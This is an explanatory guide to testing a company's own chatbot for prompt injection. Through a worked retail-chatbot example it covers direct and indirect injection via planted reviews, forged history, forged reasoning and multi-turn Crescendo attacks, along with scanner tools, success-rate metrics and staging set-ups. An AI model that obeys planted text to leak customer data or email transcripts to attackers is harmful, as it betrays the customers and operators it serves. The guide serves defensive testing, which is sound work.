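# Testing your own chatbot for prompt injection: scanners, defences and what a clean scan shows

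## What is prompt injection, and what can it do to a chatbot?

Prompt injection is an attack on applications built around a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. He stresses that the target is the application, not the model itself. The weakness appears when a developer combines their instructions with text that somebody else wrote.

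The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, put prompt injection first on its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten if the ranking were based only on recorded incidents. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to block the attack, so that few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the public count cannot confirm it.

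The applications at risk include ordinary website chatbots. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website. They found the plugins' code on 10,417 sites in a web archive from August 2024 and on 17,474 in one from April 2025, though only 125 of the 200 sites they spot-checked had a working chatbot. Developers can test such a chatbot with a scanner, a program that sends many attack prompts to a target and scores the replies automatically. How much a scan can establish depends on the cause of the weakness, which is the way the application builds the text it sends to the model.

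### How the application assembles its text

For example, a retailer might have a support chatbot on its website. The developer has written a system prompt, which is a set of instructions sent to the model with every conversation. In it, the developer tells the model to answer questions about products and orders, stay polite, and never discuss one customer with another. A knowledge base holds the returns policy and the product pages, including their customer reviews. The model can also call two tools, which are functions that the application runs when the model outputs a request for them. One looks up an order by its number, and the other emails a transcript of the chat to an address.

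When a customer asks whether a certain kettle switches itself off, the application searches the knowledge base for passages that resemble the question. It then joins the system prompt, the conversation so far, the new question and the retrieved passages into one text and sends it to the model. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model returns either a reply or a request to call a tool. If it returns a tool request, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again.

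Each piece of this text carries a role label: system for the developer's instructions, user for the customer's messages, assistant for the model's earlier replies, and tool for what a function returned. Model makers train their models to give system text the most authority and tool output the least, which is called the instruction hierarchy. The labels are markers in the same stream of tokens as the rest of the text. No separate mechanism enforces them, so whether the model follows the hierarchy depends on its training.

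Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role labels affect the role a model assigns to text. They trained small classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activations, which role the model assigns to each token. The training data consisted of identical passages wrapped in different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then ran a short conversation about gardening through an open-weight OpenAI model. The passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% on average with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. The model assigned the role based on how the passages sounded, and the labels made little difference.

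Behavioural tests are more persuasive than a classifier's reading of activations, which is indirect evidence. Ye and colleagues had an agent (a model that acts through tools) summarise a web page containing a hidden order to upload a secret file. A plain fake command succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on all but one of the models. When the page also contained forged reasoning in the model's own style, the success rate rose to 56–70%. In an ablation, they reworded forged reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

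The labels still give some protection. Kaya and colleagues found that attackers could make a chatbot perform unauthorised tasks in 25–100% of cases when the plugin let them write under a privileged role, compared with 0–25% when it confined them to the user role. The boundary between roles is therefore a learned tendency, sometimes a strong one, but an attacker who finds the right wording can still get across it.

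### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the chat. Suppose a visitor to the retailer's site poses as technical staff, claims that the usual rules are suspended for maintenance, and asks the chatbot to look up another customer's order and email a transcript to an outside address. The application adds this message to the assembled text like any other. If the model complies, it outputs a request to call the order-lookup tool with that order's number. The application runs the lookup under its own credentials, which adds the customer's name and address to the text. The model then outputs a call to the email function, with every component working as programmed.

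Some chatbots also let an attacker forge the conversation history. Eight of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined stored the history in the visitor's browser and accepted it back without checking it, so an attacker could insert fake messages, in most cases including system messages. The researchers tried this on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the system prompt worked on 1% of the sites, but adding a forged system message raised that to 56%. The plugin's maker has since fixed the fault.

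An indirect injection is text that an attacker has planted in something the chatbot reads, such as a web page, document, email or record. People discussing prompt injection had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing, until *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) demonstrated the indirect kind against real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat. The planted text need not be visible to people. *Generative AI Models* (German Federal Office for Information Security, 2024) describes instructions hidden in special characters that a model processes but a screen does not display.

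For the retailer, the obvious place to plant text is a product review. The attacker posts a review of the kettle that includes a passage addressed to the chatbot. When the application next refreshes its knowledge base, it copies the review along with the rest of the page. Some days later, a customer asks an ordinary question about the kettle, the search retrieves the review, and the application pastes it into the assembled text. If the model follows the passage, the customer gets an answer the attacker chose, perhaps with a link to a fake payment page. If the customer has already given an order number, their details are also in the assembled text, so the attacker could exploit those too. The review stays in place, so it can affect the next person who asks.

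Kaya and colleagues checked how often chatbots on real shops take in text posted by customers, without planting anything themselves. They picked 100 online shops at random among those running one plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. When asked about a particular complaint, 13 of the chatbots repeated details that could only have come from a review. The true share is probably higher, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots declined to discuss customers at all. Exposure does not mean that an attack would succeed. In the researchers' simulated shop, planted instructions worked in all ten runs for some combinations of model and set-up and in none for many others.

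### Jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get content that the model's maker forbids, such as a recipe for an illegal drug. Kaya and colleagues distinguish this from prompt injection by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves only the model's provider and an untrusted user, while prompt injection also involves the developer whose application the attacker is misusing. The injected request can look harmless. No model maker forbids looking up an order or writing a few lines of Python, but the retailer running the chatbot does not want it doing these things for strangers.

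People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, as Willison (2024) complained. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted text to untrusted text, in a remark reprinted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a post by the security vendor Pillar Security. A product that promises "prompt injection protection" may therefore address either problem, so a developer has to check which attacks it covers.

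### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Applications query databases in a language called SQL. A careless application builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL where a name belongs can get the database to execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The application gives the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as values for the blanks, so the database cannot interpret that text as a command, whatever it contains.

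In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating prompt injection as the same mistake as SQL injection. The two look alike, and many security professionals treat them as the same. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the remedy for SQL injection works because it enforces a distinction databases already make between commands and data. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. In his view, training the model to favour instructions, marking out the data and scanning for suspicious phrases all try to impose that distinction on a technology that does not have it.

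David C proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy. In computer security, this is a component that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into using its privileges for them. The retailer's chatbot fits the description closely because it can query the order database and the visitor cannot. Engineers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of looking for a fix. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

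He says only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, so a future model with a real separate channel for data might still do it. Experiments by Ye and colleagues support him on models in use, at least for the 2025 models they tested. The designers had supplied a marker for data, but text in the right style overrode it.

When a tester finds an SQL injection, the programmer can parameterise the faulty query, which makes that query safe against every input, including those the tester never tried. With prompt injection, a developer who blocks the wording that worked blocks only that wording. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

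### What the attacker gains

How much harm prompt injection causes depends on what the application lets the model read and do. Building up the retailer's chatbot one piece at a time shows this.

| What the chatbot has | What an injection could then cause |
|---|---|
| System prompt and conversation only | A leaked system prompt; unrelated work done at the retailer's expense; false answers, mostly to the person who typed the attack |
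| Also a knowledge base that takes in reviews | False answers and phishing links in other customers' chats |
| Also the order-lookup tool | Names, addresses and purchases disclosed to the wrong person, if the tool does not check who is asking |
| Also the transcript email function | Customers' data sent to an attacker; phishing mail from the retailer's own address |

Kaya and colleagues tested a case close to the one in the last row. They gave a simulated shop chatbot a tool for posting short notices to a staff channel, then tried to make it post a malicious link to a channel that the whole company reads. Typing into the chat as an ordinary visitor, they succeeded in every run against three Gemini models and almost never against five OpenAI models. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the results are of little use as a ranking, but they show that two shops with identical settings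 could face very different risks if their chatbots run on different models.

Willison's rule of thumb in *Prompt injection* (2025) is that a system is vulnerable to data theft if it has a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The retailer's chatbot has all three, because it can look up orders, read reviews and send email. Removing one of them can close that route to theft, and the choice of permissions is a large part of any defence, but Willison notes that the trifecta covers only stolen data. A chatbot with no access to orders could still send phishing mail. David C gives developers a broader test, which is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

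The chatbot's replies can therefore be a poor guide to whether an attack has worked. The customer who asked about the kettle may get a correct and friendly answer while, in the same turn, the model uses the email function to send the transcript to the attacker.

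## How does a prompt-injection scanner work, and which tool suits which test?

A scanner usually has access only to the chatbot's replies. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare their scanner, *garak*, to Nmap, an older program that maps a network by sending packets to it and analysing the responses.

The open-source tools garak, PyRIT, promptfoo, Giskard and Spikee all work roughly this way. They differ mainly in where their attacks come from and how much of a real application they can reach.

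### From connector to report

The scanner sends each attack through a connector, the code that passes a prompt to the target and brings back the reply. For the retailer's chatbot, the connector would send the prompt to the web address that the chat window uses, in the same format, and pick the answer out of the response. It also handles logging in and waits when the target is busy. garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* calls this part a generator, while PyRIT and Spikee call it a target. The connector determines what the scan tests, so a developer who gives the scanner only a model's name and an access key is testing the bare model, without the retailer's system prompt, product reviews or order-lookup tool.

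The attacks come from a fixed collection or from a model that writes them. garak groups its attacks into probes, each for one kind of weakness, and a single run can send thousands of prompts. To build each prompt, its probes for indirect injection take a task such as summarising a document, add a harmless document (facts about the Eiffel Tower, legal extracts or a CV), and hide an instruction in the document to output a particular phrase. garak then searches the reply for that phrase.

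The scanner can also reword or encode a prompt before sending it. Derczynski and colleagues list paraphrasing, translating into another language and back, and encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The altered prompt may get past a filter that would catch the original, but the target has to be able to read it. In an old example in NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, more kinds of encoded attack worked on ChatGPT than on an earlier, weaker GPT-3 model, presumably because ChatGPT could decode more of them. These alterations are called buffs in garak, converters in PyRIT and plugins in Spikee.

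When the reply arrives, the evaluator checks whether the attack succeeded. garak calls this part a detector, and uses "evaluator" for the code that turns the detectors' results into pass and fail counts.

In the last step, garak reports the results. It writes a record for each prompt with the replies and the detectors' results, a separate log of successful attacks, and a summary page. The summary can group the results under OWASP's list or another catalogue of weaknesses. Derczynski and colleagues point out that the grouping affects the top-level results, so the same scan can look better or worse depending on the catalogue.

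### Attack success rate

The usual headline figure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all scored attempts × 100%

An attempt that ends in a connection error has no verdict, so it belongs in neither count. Some reports give the number of passes instead, so the reader has to subtract to find the number of successful attacks. For example, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2026) lists garak results for Moonshot AI's model Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. On a probe that hides an injection in a text for translation from English into French, the model passed 55 times out of 256, so the attack succeeded 201 times, a rate of 78.5%. On another probe from the same family, which uses the Eiffel Tower facts, the model passed 215 times out of 256, for an attack success rate of 16%. Pooling the two gives 47%, which is far from both rates, so a success rate is useful only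 when the report also identifies the attacks that produced it.

A scan may also test far fewer prompts than the number of attempts suggests. Models choose their words partly at random, so scanners often send the same prompt several times. According to NVIDIA, garak asks for ten replies to each prompt by default, so a row of 840 results covers only 84 prompts. Twenty successes among the 840 could come from two prompts that work every time or from twenty that each work once in ten tries. The success rate is 2.4% in both cases, but an attacker with one of the reliable prompts needs only one try.

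The rate also depends on how a tool counts repeated tries. Suppose an attack works one time in ten and each try is independent. A tool that counts each try separately will report a success rate of 10%, while a tool that counts five tries as one attempt will report 41%, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds.

Since version 0.14.1, garak has reported confidence intervals for its attack success rates, according to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools. It calculates them by bootstrapping, which means resampling the results at random many times to see how much the rate varies. The interval reflects chance variation among the attacks garak sent and does not apply to attacks outside its collection.

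Whether an attack has succeeded also depends on what the chatbot would have done without it. If the retailer's chatbot writes Python for anyone who asks, an attack that gets it to write Python has achieved nothing. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a feature that tests whether the target shows a behaviour without an attack. It also separates an attack's technique from its aim, so a report can show which techniques work for which aims. The feature was still experimental and incomplete in July 2026.

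### Static, tailored and multi-turn attacks

Static collections are cheap to run and easy to repeat. A developer can send the same prompts before and after a change and compare the rates, allowing for some randomness in the replies. But anyone can read the collection, including the companies that train models and build filters. Derczynski and colleagues note that defenders may aim to score well against known attacks without caring whether the protection works against new ones. A general collection also contains nothing about the retailer's orders or returns policy.

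Giskard and promptfoo can use a language model to write attacks for a specific application. Giskard's *How the Scan Works* describes generators that write attacks based on the developer's description of a chatbot, so each chatbot gets different test cases. For the retailer, the model might write a message from a courier who urgently needs a customer's address. Such attacks are closer to what a real attacker would try, but they make results harder to compare. If a smaller share of attacks succeeds one month than the month before, the chatbot may have improved or the model may have written weaker attacks. Replaying saved attacks from the first month would show which explanation is right.

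An adaptive attack takes account of the target's replies or its defences. An attack can be tailored without being adaptive, as when a model writes a hundred messages from a general description of the chatbot and sends them all unchanged. Many adaptive attacks run over several turns of one conversation. In Crescendo, a technique available in Giskard, PyRIT and Spikee, the attacking model opens with harmless questions and moves towards its goal as the chatbot answers. A visitor to the retailer's site might start by asking how order numbers work and only much later ask about somebody else's order. The chatbot might grant that last request even if it would refuse the same request sent alone, and a single-turn scan would miss this.

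Multi-turn attacks cost more to run. A hundred conversations of five turns each require 500 replies from the chatbot and about as many messages from the attacking model. If a third model is the evaluator, it also makes at least 100 judgements. Spikee can reduce the cost by sending the static prompt first and starting a dynamic attack only if that prompt fails, according to its package page, Reversec's *Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation*.

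### String matching and model judges

The simplest evaluator searches the reply for a string, which works well when the tester can design the attack so that success produces a recognisable one. One of Reversec's 2026 attack sets relies on "canary" strings, some of which are Markdown image tags (short codes that tell a chat window to display a picture). An attacker can have the model write private data into the picture's address. If the chat window displays images from any site, printing the tag is enough to leak the data, because the visitor's browser fetches the picture from that address.

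String matching is much less useful when a successful attack has no fixed wording. An injection that makes the retailer's chatbot promise refunds it does not offer could succeed in countless phrasings. Derczynski and colleagues say that a string-matching detector finds only a single known issue and does not generalise to new ones. They supplement theirs with classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognise one kind of output. Other tools give a general-purpose language model a description of what counts as a failure and use it as the judge. The judge can recognise a false refund promise in any wording, but Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities* cautions that it "can be wrong either way".

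Whichever method the evaluator uses, it will not detect the transcript that the retailer's chatbot emailed to an attacker if it receives only the chatbot's reply. A developer who writes their own connector can make it return the chatbot's tool calls along with the reply. A simple string search of those calls could then find any email to the test address specified in the attack.

### garak and Spikee

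garak is probably the closest of the five to a conventional vulnerability scanner. It is free under the Apache 2.0 licence, and NVIDIA's *garak* describes it as actively updated by both the company and the community. Version 0.15.0 was available by June 2026. It connects to models from the main providers and to any web interface that returns plain text or JSON, a common data format, once the developer has described the interface in a short configuration file. Version 0.14.1 added a connector for WebSockets, which keep a connection open for live messages. By default garak runs probes for many unrelated problems, such as toxic language and invented software packages, so a developer interested in prompt injection should select the relevant ones.

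garak's indirect-injection probes have a limitation when the target is a whole application. The task, the document and the injection all travel in one prompt. For a bare model, this is a reasonable imitation of an application that has just retrieved a document. If garak sends the same prompt to the retailer's chat endpoint, however, everything arrives as a customer's message, and the planted text never passes through the knowledge base. The result shows how the chatbot treats a document that a customer pastes in, and a planted review could fare differently.

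For chatbots with tools, garak has a probe named agent_breaker, which runs only if the developer selects it by name. The developer lists the tools and what they do, or garak gets the list from the chatbot. An attacking model looks for weaknesses in each tool, writes an attack, and tries again with an improved version based on the reply, up to five times per tool by default. Each try opens a new conversation, unlike a Crescendo attack, which builds up pressure within one. garak checks for success by talking to the chatbot, so if the chatbot falsely claims to have sent an email, garak could count the attack as successful.

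The security firm Reversec develops Spikee, now at version 0.9.4. The tester first generates a set of attacks by combining documents, jailbreaks and instructions, then runs them against a target. For a bare model, Spikee generates full prompts, including the task and optionally a system message. For an application, it generates only what an outsider could supply, such as a chat message or a document. Spikee can also test a filter separately from the chatbot.

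Reversec says a test typically starts with writing a custom connector. This takes more work than filling in a configuration file, but it makes Spikee well suited to indirect injection, because the connector can carry out every step of the attack. On a test copy of the retailer's shop, it could post a review, refresh the knowledge base, ask about the kettle and return the answer. Capitella's *Spikee* works through a similar test of an email-summarising service, using a custom set of attacks and a custom connector. Spikee reports the success rate for each type of attack and alteration. The tester can also extract the successful attacks into a new set to check a fix.

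### promptfoo and Giskard

promptfoo is a command-line program and library for testing applications built on language models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reported OpenAI's plan to buy the company behind it on 9 March 2026. Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI and says that the tool remains open source under the MIT licence. OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses, while continuing the open-source project. A model maker therefore controls a tool that developers use to test its own models and its rivals'. The licence does at least allow anyone to inspect the code or maintain a separate version.

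promptfoo's co-founder, Ian Webster, has published a comparison with garak, which is a vendor's account of a competitor. Webster, in *Promptfoo vs Garak*, says that promptfoo analyses the developer's system prompt and generates thousands of attacks to suit the application. It connects over the web, through Python scripts or by operating a browser. He also says it has tests for retrieval-augmented generation, including commands in retrieved text and corrupted entries in the knowledge base. For chatbots with tools, he lists multi-turn escalation and tampering with the values that the model passes to a function. The reports map findings to OWASP's list, MITRE ATLAS and the EU AI Act, among others.

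Webster describes garak as a library of static attacks that still focuses on single-turn responses. That description is out of date, because garak's agent_breaker revises its attacks and aims them at tools. He gives no measurements of which program finds more weaknesses, so a developer choosing between them would have to run both on the same application.

Giskard is a company with an open-source scanner and a paid platform. On 2 April, Giskard (2026) announced version 3 of its open-source library and said a new vulnerability scan would follow. The scan's package, giskard-scan, was still in beta (1.0.0b2) in June. One model writes attacks from the developer's description and runs them as single messages or conversations, and a second model judges the replies. Some generators instead replay fixed collections of attacks. Because the attacks are sent as messages to the chatbot, a developer who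 wants to test how it handles planted reviews would have to plant them separately.

The scan returns a test suite that the developer can rerun. Giskard recommends using the scan to discover unknown weaknesses and hand-written checks to protect behaviour that the developer already cares about. The paid platform, Giskard Hub, has more than 50 probes in 11 categories. Giskard's *Release Notes* (2026) date version 3.0.0 to 1 September and say it can test any AI agent with a JSON interface. Giskard's *Vulnerability Scanning* describes an overall grade from A to D, which is easy to show to a manager, but a developer will need the individual failures behind it to fix anything.

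### PyRIT

PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for exploring a system by hand and a Python framework for building custom tests. PyRIT can reach a complete application over the web, through WebSockets or with Playwright, a program that operates a browser automatically. Playwright would suit a shop whose chatbot comes from a plugin with no documented interface, since PyRIT can use it to type into the chat window as a visitor would.

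PyRIT 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026 and 1.1.0 on 4 September, according to *PyRIT*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake. Version 1.2.1 has followed. The 1.0.0 release renamed core concepts and changed how PyRIT stores conversations, so older scripts need rewriting. It also added some techniques from garak. The stored conversations may include harmful prompts and leaked data, so Rubinlake advises keeping them in an isolated environment.

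Rubinlake regards PyRIT as a toolkit for experienced testers, because the user has to choose the objectives, targets and scorers (PyRIT's word for evaluators). Rubinlake suggests indirect injection and data theft through tools as possible objectives for a trial. The tester would probably have to build these attacks from PyRIT's components and find a way to plant the injected text. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) tests PyRIT hands-on on AI agents, but it dates from 15 June, before the redesign. Microsoft also offers a hosted service built on PyRIT, the AI Red Teaming Agent, which covers both models and agents and has been available as a public preview.

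### Choosing a tool

| Task | Suitable tools | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a bare model | garak; Spikee with full prompts | The model's name and an access key |
| Testing an application's chat endpoint | promptfoo or Giskard for tailored attacks; garak for known ones; PyRIT if the only way in is a browser | A connection to the endpoint and, for tailored attacks, a description of the chatbot |
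| Testing a document-reading chatbot | Spikee with a custom connector; promptfoo, on its maker's account | A way to plant a test document and a question that retrieves it |
| Testing a tool-using chatbot | garak's agent_breaker; PyRIT for experienced testers; promptfoo, on its maker's account | A list of the tools, harmless test versions of them and a record of the calls |
| Automated check before release | garak or Spikee with static attacks; a saved Giskard suite; promptfoo | A fixed set of attacks and a limit on the success rate |

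The retailer's chatbot fits several rows, and no single tool covers them all equally well, so a sensible combination would be garak's static probes for known attacks, agent_breaker for the order-lookup and email tools, and Spikee with a custom connector for the reviews. A developer with less time could start with promptfoo or Giskard, which need little more than a description of the chatbot and a connection to it, and manually add a test with a planted review.

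An automated check before release has different requirements from a search for new weaknesses. Developers commonly run a set of tests whenever someone changes the code, and a failure can block the release. Webster says teams often run a small subset of promptfoo's tests on every change and a full scan each night. Rubinlake advises against letting PyRIT block a release, because the AI models that judge its results can give inconsistent verdicts and raise false alarms. Rubinlake recommends running PyRIT nightly or before a release, with a security engineer reviewing the findings.

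Static attacks and string-matching evaluators are more consistent, so they make a better basis for a check that can block a release. The chatbot's replies will still vary, and if the developer allows no successful attacks, an unchanged chatbot may pass one day and fail the next. Repeating each prompt several times and setting a limit on the rate of successful attacks reduces this problem, although a single success that exposes a customer's address should still stop the release. The developer should also use the same scanner version for all the scans being compared, because these tools change every few weeks and an update to the attacks or the evaluator can change the success rate even when the chatbot has stayed the same.

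## How does a developer prepare and run a scan on a deployed chatbot?

A scanner can send hundreds of attacks in a few minutes. Most of the work comes before the scan, when the developer decides where to send the attacks and what counts as a success. Much of the rest is reading the replies that the evaluator flagged afterwards.

### OWASP's testing guidance

*LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in OWASP's list of risks, mainly describes the problem. It defines the vulnerability as user prompts altering a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. That definition does not require an attacker, so it would cover a customer whose badly worded question makes the chatbot ramble. A tester needs a narrower definition, or the results will include many odd but harmless replies.

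The entry is more useful on testing, where it advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted user. For the retailer, that means asking what the order-lookup tool would do if the model sent it a hostile request for any reason. SC Media counts such adversarial testing among the defences in OWASP's 2025 guidance, which make prompt injection harder to exploit but don't eliminate it. OWASP has since revised its Top 10 list. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* puts sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) third in the 2026 version. The retailer has most reason to test for these two.

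The OWASP AI Testing Guide is closer to a test plan. Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, dates version 1.0 to November 2025. Its 32 tests cover the application (14), the model (7), the infrastructure (6) and the data (5). Direct and indirect injection have separate tests, which supports scanning the chat box and the reviews separately. Other tests cover leaks of sensitive data, disclosure of the system prompt and the limits on an agent's behaviour. The categories overlap, so one planted review that makes the retailer's chatbot email a transcript to a stranger could count as a failure in several of them. A developer who reports by category should make clear that it is one flaw. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for projects at an early stage.

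OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* gives developers nine steps for testing against prompt injection, from collecting the attacks to rerunning the test. Most of the workflow described here agrees with those steps.

Guidance differs on when to set the pass mark. OWASP AI Exchange has the tester judge the severity of the harm after an attack succeeds, while Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends setting thresholds before testing starts. IMDA's voluntary guidelines, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), draw on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications. IMDA's order seems safer for serious outcomes, because a developer close to a release date may find a 2% attack success rate easier to excuse after seeing it. But nobody can foresee every kind of harm, so some judgement afterwards is unavoidable.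 The retailer could decide in advance that a single disclosure of another customer's order stops the release, and leave unexpected results for later discussion.

### Listing what an attacker can reach

The developer first lists every place where outsiders' text can enter what the application sends to the model. For the retailer, these include the chat box, the product reviews and any product descriptions that may come from manufacturers. The order-lookup tool is also on the list because, although it reads only the retailer's own database, it returns delivery notes that customers typed at the checkout. So is the conversation history if the visitor's browser stores it, as with some of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined.

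The developer should also note who can write to each of these places and how. Anyone can type into the chat box, but a review might require a purchase and a moderator's approval. OWASP AI Exchange recommends planting test text through the same access an attacker would realistically have. A developer who writes the test review straight into the database bypasses the review form and the moderator, and may fix a problem that no outsider could cause or miss a change that the form makes to the text.

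The list of tools and data should describe what each tool can do, regardless of how the system prompt tells the model to use it. The retailer's system prompt forbids discussing one customer with another, but the lookup function uses a database account that can read every order, so an attacker could reach any of them.

A scan will rarely cover the whole list. OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to set a minimum coverage beforehand and to report whatever they left out, because it treats gaps in coverage as findings. If the retailer has no time to test the delivery notes, the tester should note that in the scan report.

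### Turning feared outcomes into success conditions

A scanner can only check for specific conditions, such as whether a certain string appears in a reply or whether a certain function ran with a certain value. The developer therefore has to translate each feared outcome, such as "the chatbot leaks customer data", into a condition that a program can test. A common method is to plant a marker, a random string, where only a successful attack should reveal it.

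| Feared outcome | What the tester sets up | Success condition |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot reveals its system prompt | A marker in the system prompt of the test copy | The marker appears in a reply |
| A visitor obtains another customer's order | Two test customers, with a marker in the second customer's delivery note | The lookup returns the second customer's record during the first customer's chat |
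| A transcript goes to an attacker | A test mailbox at an outside address | The email function sends a message to any address except the customer's own |
| A review puts a phishing link into an answer | A review with a link to a domain that the developer owns | The domain appears in a reply to another customer |
| The chatbot promises a refund that the policy excludes | A short written statement of the refund policy | A model judge or a person finds such a promise in the reply |

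Conditions on tool calls are usually the most reliable. OWASP AI Exchange advises checking for downstream effects where they occur, because that typically works better than searching the model's output. In one of its examples, a support ticket contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to fetch a database password and put it in the answer. The matching condition is met when the password tool runs, followed by any tool that sends data outside the system.

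A condition can also be too loose. OWASP AI Exchange suggests detecting a leaked phone number by looking for any series of digits. That might work for a chatbot that rarely prints numbers, but the retailer's chatbot often prints prices and order numbers, which would trigger false alarms. Replacing the test customer's phone number with a marker and searching for that marker would avoid most of them, but it would still miss a leak that the chatbot translated or paraphrased.

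Markers cause a different problem when they appear in the attack itself. For example, a planted review might tell the chatbot to print a certain phrase, which the evaluator then searches for in the reply. A chatbot that quotes the review to warn the customer about it will print the phrase too, even though the attack failed. The tester can avoid this by writing an attack that describes the marker without containing it, such as one that asks the chatbot to join two separate words into one.

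Before the scan, the tester can find prompts with this fault by running them against a dummy target, included with NVIDIA's garak, that repeats every prompt it receives. If the evaluator flags an attack against this target, quoting alone is enough to trigger it. The tester should also make the email function send a message to the outside test mailbox and confirm that the evaluator reports a success. Without this check, a faulty connector that never returns the tool calls could produce a falsely clean result.

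For tools, the developer also has to decide whether to count the model's call or its effect as a successful attack. If the model calls the lookup function for another customer's order, it has already followed the attacker's instructions, but no data leaks if the function rejects the call. The table counts an attack as successful only if the function returns the record. Rejected calls are worth logging separately, because they show how often the attacker controlled the model and only the function prevented the harm.

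### Getting permission

A developer can authorise tests of their own code, but a chatbot usually depends on other companies' systems. The model may run on its maker's servers, the website on a hosting company's, and the chat window on a plugin maker's. Each company may have rules about security testing, so the developer should read them and get written permission where required. Someone who works for the retailer also needs approval from whoever is responsible for the website, and should tell the security team the date of the scan so that they don't mistake it for an attack.

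The model provider's terms need the closest reading, because a scan looks much like an attack to the provider. One account sends hundreds of messages that try to override instructions, and the provider may restrict such tests or suspend the account automatically. If the live chatbot uses the same account, a suspension would take it offline, so the scan should have its own account or at least its own access key. Running only the relevant attacks also reduces this risk. The retailer, for example, can leave out garak's attempts to produce malware.

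### Building a staging copy

The scan should run against a staging copy, a separate installation of the application that no customer uses. OWASP AI Exchange recommends giving it the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. Results from a copy with a newer model or a shorter system prompt may not apply to the production chatbot.

The staging copy has to differ from the live chatbot in some ways, because a successful attack on an exact copy would send real emails about real people. The staging database holds invented customers, and each test account has a known set of orders. The invented records should keep the format of the real ones, because an application filter that recognises postcodes and phone numbers by their format could miss obviously fake values and seem less effective than it is.

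In the staging copy, it is better to leave the email function's name, description and usual reply unchanged and divert its messages to a test mailbox, so that the model gets the same text as in production. If the function is removed, the scan can't show whether the model would misuse it. If the function returns an error saying that email is off during testing, the model may stop partway through an attack that would have continued on the live site. The same applies to refunds, bookings and any other action the chatbot can take.

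To be able to reconstruct each attempt, the developer should log the assembled text, the retrieved passages, the filter's decisions, every tool call with its values, the function's response and the final reply. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* also recommends recording the model version, which matters when a provider updates a model without changing its name. The developer should store the logs where the chatbot's tools cannot reach them, so that a successful attack cannot alter them. Because the customers are invented, the developer can keep the logs for as long as they are useful.

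Finally, the scan needs a spending limit. One attempt can require several calls to the model. If the average is two calls of 4,000 tokens each, 300 attempts use 2.4 million tokens, not counting those used by a model that writes attacks or judges replies. An injection can also send the model into a loop of tool calls. A hard limit on the test account caps the cost, but the developer should exclude any attempts it interrupts when calculating the success rate.

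### Choosing the attacks

OWASP AI Exchange suggests starting with a public collection of attacks or the set that comes with a scanner, then checking whether it covers the known types, such as overriding instructions, confusing roles and encoding text. The developer next removes attacks whose success they would accept. The retailer, for example, may not care whether its chatbot can be made to write a poem about a kettle. The developer keeps the removed attacks in case that judgement changes.

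The developer then has to adapt what is left to the retailer's own tools and data. IMDA suggests BIPIA, a Microsoft benchmark for indirect injection, but warns that such benchmarks may not suit an application as they stand and treats them as sources of techniques and goals. It does not recommend any public benchmark for data leaks, because the sensitive data depends on what the application can read. For example, the developer could change an attack that asks a generic assistant for a secret word into one that asks the retailer's chatbot for the second test customer's address.

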